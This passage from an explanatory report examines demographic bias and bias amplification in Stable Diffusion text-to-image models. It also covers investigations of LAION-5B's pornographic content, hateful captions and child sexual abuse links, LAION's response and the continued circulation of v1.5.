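The cards also state that results are "significantly worse" for prompts in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) measure such differences by translating simple nouns such as "dog", "airplane" and "face" and generating a set of images for each word in each language. If a model covers the concept in a given language, the images should be consistent with one another and match the subject of the English images. Their examples come from Stable Diffusion 2 and three other generators and span seven languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hebrew and Indonesian. They found that how well a model covers a concept varies considerably with the language.

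Spanish and Hebrew speakers therefore cannot learn what to expect from a single warning about all non-English prompts. A test with nouns also does not show who appears in the pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote all their prompts in English, as did the researchers who compared v1-4's pictures with its training data, so their results do not show whether a Hindi prompt for "a person" would produce a different default.

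### Does the training data explain the skew?

Rombach and Esser attributed the default to training on English captions, but the developers chose to use those captions, since LAION-5B held almost as many image-caption pairs in other languages. English captions could plausibly explain why the model's kitchens and front doors look Western, but they explain the other findings less well. A shortage of Hindi or Swahili captions would not cause the model to depict engineers as men or thieves as dark-skinned.

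Girrbach and colleagues looked for a more specific link between data and model by using software to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, the earlier and smaller dataset, by perceived gender and race. Men, and people labeled Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related text more often than expected, which fits the thugs and terrorists that v1-4 drew. They also counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions contained particular words. A simple linear formula based on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence that much of the bias follows the data, but it is a correlation, and LAION-400M is not the dataset CompVis listed for v1.

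A model could also exaggerate a skew in its data, which is called bias amplification. In *Fair Diffusion* (2023), Felix Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION images that resembled the prompts, and found amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar asked why a model trained to imitate its data would do this. They used 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 pictures for each combination with both v1-4 and v1.5. For each occupation, they measured how far the share of women in the generated pictures was from 50%, then subtracted the same distance for the training pictures. When 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women and 10% of those in the generated pictures are, the distances are 25 and 40 points, so amplification is 15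 points.

Compared with all training images whose captions named the occupation, v1-4 appeared to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 points on average. But the captions differed from the audit prompts, which never mentioned gender. Captions often do, especially when the person's gender is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, against 30% for male mechanics. A fair comparison should therefore leave out captions that indicate gender and favour those worded like the prompts.

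| Training images used for comparison | Amplification in v1-4 (points) | Amplification in v1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts for v1-4, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. Friedrich and colleagues selected images by their resemblance to the prompt rather than by their captions, so their comparison may have had the same problem.

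This explanation doesn't change the pictures a user gets. People who want a picture of a mechanic usually type "a mechanic", and the model has learned that captions with no mention of gender tend to go with men. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women, so an audit with a single prompt can be badly misleading.

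The same habit could help produce the white default. If caption writers tend to mention race only when the person is not white, the model will learn to associate the word "person" on its own with white people, even if the training data includes many pictures of other people. Seshadri and colleagues tested only gender, so this remains a guess. If it is right, developers would have to change the captions as well as add more pictures of non-white people.

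### CLIP, filters and settings

The LAION data may not be the only source of bias, because CLIP's encoding of the prompt may also be biased. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts in the encoded text, during denoising and in the finished picture. It found disparities at all three stages in v1-4, 2.0 and 2.1, so the problem is not limited to v1's encoder. Measuring how much the encoder contributes would require replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's effect from that of the LAION data, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

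CompVis also trained the later checkpoints on images selected by an aesthetic filter, which can change who appears in the data even if nobody intends it to. Luccioni and colleagues note that when OpenAI filtered explicit images out of DALL·E 2's training data, this contributed to bias amplification. The effect of Stable Diffusion's aesthetic filter would be fairly easy to check, since CompVis trained v1-1 before applying it. But the main audits of v1 all used v1-4 or v1.5, so they cannot show whether the filter made the model default to white people more often.

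The settings used to generate an image may also contribute to bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how they affect the gender of "lawyer" images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It looks only at how the results change between settings and does not estimate the original bias in LAION-5B, because captions and prompts differ so much.

### Later models

Version 2 did not correct the gender skew. In the middle fifth of professions, where women are 47% of US workers, Luccioni and colleagues matched 23% of its pictures to groups tied to "woman", down from 32% for v1-4. The share for DALL·E 2 was 6%, although OpenAI had announced a technique to make its pictures of people more diverse.

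*BiasIG* (2026) compares v1.5 with seven later models, including Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. When the prompt did not specify a person's sex or race, every model except v1.5 produced a fairly even balance of men and women but did poorly on racial diversity.

Not every generator made progress on gender. In spring 2024, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala gave two commercial generators the same list of occupations, chosen to range from almost entirely female to almost entirely male (*The Digital Mirror*, 2025). Ideogram drew 153 women and 138 men, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew 39 women and 272 men.

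## What did investigators find in LAION-5B?

The Stable Diffusion v1 cards warned that LAION-5B contained "adult material". Investigators later also found hateful captions, private photographs of children and about 1,000 links to images that outside reviewers confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody knows exactly which of these images the model was trained on. But LAION's software had tagged most of the known CSAM as unsafe, and the model's developers could have left tagged images out.

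### Tagged but not removed

LAION disclosed that the dataset contained sexual content. In *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported that their software had classed 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million, as "not safe for work". They tried to filter out illegal images automatically, but kept and tagged other offensive material so that researchers could study it and users could decide whether to include it. They also encouraged developers to state, for example in a model card, which tagged images they had used.

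Rombach and Esser's model cards list filters for image size, watermarks and predicted attractiveness, but none for sexual content. The watermark scores came from LAION's metadata, which also included a score for sexual content, so filtering on that score too would have taken little extra work.

For version 2, the developers added that filter. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, they trained the model from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B from which they had removed explicit pornography using LAION's classifier. In the version 2.1 card, reproduced on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, the warning about "adult material" became one about "adult, violent and sexual content". That card presents the filter as a partial remedy and omits the words "not fit for product use".

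The developers also loosened the filter for the last 155,000 training steps of version 2.1, removing only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. The card's paragraph on training data mentions only the earlier, strict setting. The looser filter may be one reason Ghosh and Caliskan still got sexualised pictures of women from version 2.1.

### Pornography and hateful captions

The developers of Stable Diffusion v1 had a warning about LAION's data ten months before the model's release. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the earlier LAION-400M dataset. When they typed harmless words such as "Asian", "Nigerian" or "aunty" into its search tool, they got pornographic images. Some results depicted rape, and others were doctored pictures of famous women.

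The search tool could have exaggerated the problem, so Birhane and colleagues also searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 entries whose caption contained "desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 11,782 (34%) had at least one of seven sexual terms in the caption or web address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". LAION's software had tagged only 164 of those 11,782 "desi" entries as unsafe, and Birhane and colleagues concluded that the tags were unreliable.

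These percentages are probably too high because one of the seven terms was "hot", and a simple text search for those letters also finds "photo" and "hotel". This could also explain part of the disagreement with LAION's tags. The search results are better evidence because the researchers looked at the pictures. LAION improved its tagging for LAION-5B in response to the criticism.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then compared the text in LAION-400M with that in LAION-2B-en, the part of LAION-5B that CompVis used most. They ran 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second through software that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions. At that rate, it would flag about 8 million captions in all of LAION-2B-en.

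The increase is about 15%, or 12% in the researchers' most cautious comparison. They attributed it to the larger scale of the dataset, but also suggested another possible cause, which was that LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP score for including a pair from 0.3 to 0.28. The software's hatefulness scores are also only a rough measure. A political headline about immigrants and tax rises scored 0.90 out of 1, so some of the 8 million captions may be ordinary partisan news.

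In the same study, about 6% of the captions of images that LAION's classifier marked as unsafe were probably hateful. Removing those images still left hateful text in 0.24% of the remaining captions, some of it extremely abusive and attached to inoffensive pictures. The filter in version 2 checked only the images, so it could not have removed most of the hateful language.

### Counting abuse images without looking at them

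In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory made the first count of CSAM in LAION-5B and tried to measure the role that material had played in training.

People had suspected the problem for years. In 2021 a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove child sexual abuse material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022, the month of Stable Diffusion's release, someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption.

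These suspicions stayed vague partly because of the law. In the United States, it is a crime to search for CSAM or view it, even for research. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that anyone who came across such an image would also have had to report it. People therefore shared anecdotes instead of counting the images.

Thiel's team got around this with hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. From September 2023, they picked out the entries most likely to be illegal and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each image and checked its fingerprint. The team did not download or view the images. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could reject false matches. Software then identified more images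 to check.

PhotoDNA's fingerprints still match if someone has slightly altered a picture. The team also used a list of exact fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material in the United States. Exact fingerprints stop matching if the file changes at all, but LAION's metadata already contained exact fingerprints, so the team could compare the two lists even if an image was no longer online.

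In all, Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside reviewers validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", and its staff could not inspect images that had gone offline.

Published counts of the child abuse images differ, and some cover suspected entries while others cover validated ones. The Observatory's summary gave "hundreds" of known images, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gave "over 1,000". 404 Media gave 3,226 at the top of its article and "at least 2,000" further down. Stanford also revised the report six times in the week after publishing it on 20 December 2023, and again the following April. 404 Media had a copy before publication, so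 its second figure may have come from an earlier draft.

All these figures are probably too low, because about 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead. Many of those links would still have worked when developers downloaded their training images in 2022. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as others, the original number would have been about 1.4 times the number still online. They probably disappeared faster, because child-protection groups work to get them taken down. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found, which would be about 2,000 to 5,000 images if he meant the validated entries, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected ones.

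### LAION's "upper bound"

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. It said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and had used "rigorous filters" before releasing the data. Thiel thought LAION could have removed all the known material at the start if it had consulted a child-protection organisation. Instead, LAION filtered the data using software that predicted what an image showed and a list of words that was partly unsuited to the task.

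LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication. It argued that researchers should tell an affected organisation first so that the organisation can act quickly, and said the Observatory had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report, which fits LAION's account if a journalist supplied the copy.

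LAION has a point about the delay, since people could keep downloading the dataset while Stanford finished its work. But the Observatory reported the links to child-protection organisations, which could get the images themselves taken down. That mattered more to the victims than removing a list of links. LAION had also known since 2021 that its filters might have missed something.

The more important disagreement is about numbers. LAION compared the fingerprints of its images with lists from the Canadian Centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images) and Thiel.

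| Source of the list | Matches in LAION-5B | Matches in LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | 1,714 | 788 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 | 459 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 | 10 |

The lists overlap, and LAION reported a total of 2,236 different links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION called this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, and cited the total to argue that claims of "many thousands" of suspected links were wrong.

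The figure is a reasonable but imperfect upper limit on links to material that LAION's partners already knew about. LAION used only exact fingerprints, which miss a known picture if someone has resized or re-saved it. Thiel had supplied 3,114 fingerprints, but they produced 1,714 matches, and LAION did not explain the difference.

A fingerprint list contains only images that somebody has already found and recorded, so the figure is not an upper limit on all abuse images in LAION-5B. Thiel's higher estimate included undiscovered images, so LAION's comparison could not refute it. But that estimate is a guess, and the true total remains unknown.

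LAION's argument about dead links also matters less for Stable Diffusion v1 than for someone downloading the dataset today, because a link that was dead in 2024 could have supplied a training image in 2022.

### What the counts mean for Stable Diffusion v1

The matches in LAION-2B-en are the most relevant to v1. The lists overlap, so the number of distinct matched entries there is between 788 and 1,257. The first training phase of v1-1 went through about a fifth of LAION-2B-en. If CompVis drew the images at random and all the links worked, that phase would have included roughly 165 to 260 of the matched entries, plus any abuse images that no list covered.

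This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't extend to the later checkpoints, because the cards name the subsets used to train them but don't identify the images in those subsets. Partnership on AI (2024) states outright that the training data of v1.5 contained CSAM. The counts make that very likely, but they don't show that any particular image was in that data.

In reply to the report, a Stability AI spokesperson told 404 Media that Runway, not Stability AI, had released v1.5, and that Stability AI's models were trained on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B. That phrase fairly describes the training data for version 2. For v1-1 to v1-4, which Rombach and Esser developed with computing power from Stability AI, it is true only in that the developers filtered for size, watermarks and attractiveness. Thiel said the first models had learned from a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images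 tagged as unsafe.

A filter for sexual content would probably have removed most of the known abuse images. Thiel found most of them among images with high scores on LAION's classifier for such content. His team had searched mainly among high-scoring images, so this finding alone is weak evidence, but LAION saw the same pattern when it compared the fingerprint lists with the whole dataset.

It is less clear how much these images affected what the model can generate. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that they did not necessarily change the output drastically, because the model could already combine what it had learned about sexual activity with what it had learned about children, though he thought they probably had some influence. Removing only the known CSAM would therefore have left most of the danger, which would have been reduced much more by also removing explicit images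 of adults.

Thiel was also concerned about abuse images that appeared several times in the data, because repetition reinforces the likeness of a particular victim. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* supports this concern, since most of the images the researchers recovered from v1-4 had many near-duplicates in the training data. None of this shows that v1 can reproduce a specific abuse image.

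Thiel suspected that other companies' models had, to varying degrees, learned from similar material, but he could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He argued that developers of closed models should open their training data to the same scrutiny.

### Cleaning the dataset

Thiel had first hoped to get the illegal links deleted and the dataset put back online. But anyone with both versions could have compared them to get a list of links to CSAM. By the time the report came out, he thought websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, although researchers might need to keep some copies.

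On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries, in two versions. To make the less strict version, it removed about 65 million entries, so the 2,236 matched links are hidden among millions of other removed links that were harmless or merely suspicious. For the stricter version, it removed 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. LAION also conceded that current filters alone could not reliably keep CSAM out of web-scale datasets, and recommended that other developers use fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations.

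Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to photographs that potentially revealed private information about children. Lists of known abuse images could not have caught these photographs, because they were not illegal. LAION confirmed private information in only some of them but removed every link that matched the organisation's reports. The total number of such photographs in LAION-5B is unknown.

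LAION urged people to switch to Re-LAION-5B or use it to clean their existing copies of LAION-5B. There is no central register of those copies, so the old dataset is hard to withdraw and nobody can say how many copies remained in 2026. The danger also depends on what people kept. The list of links leads to fewer illegal images as websites take them down, but someone who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may still have them all.

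### The models stayed in circulation

Thiel thought the models did more harm than the dataset. In his report, he called for models based on v1.5 that lacked safety measures to be retired, and for websites to stop distributing them where feasible. He estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on v1.5, many of them adapted to produce explicit images. When he spoke to Hendrix nine days after publication, he did not know of any that had been taken down.

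Runway removed v1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before Re-LAION-5B was released. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. AI safety experts wrote in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the removal seemed to be a response to their questions.

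v1.5 remained available after the removal. By 7 September a community account had a copy on Hugging Face, which listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy in November 2025. Another copy was online in August 2026. Partnership on AI reported in November 2024 that models based on v1.5 and further trained on explicit images of adults were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web offender communities.

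The original CompVis models also remained available. In June 2026, the page for v1-1 showed 69,003 downloads in the previous month, and CompVis' card still described the problem in the dataset as "adult material".
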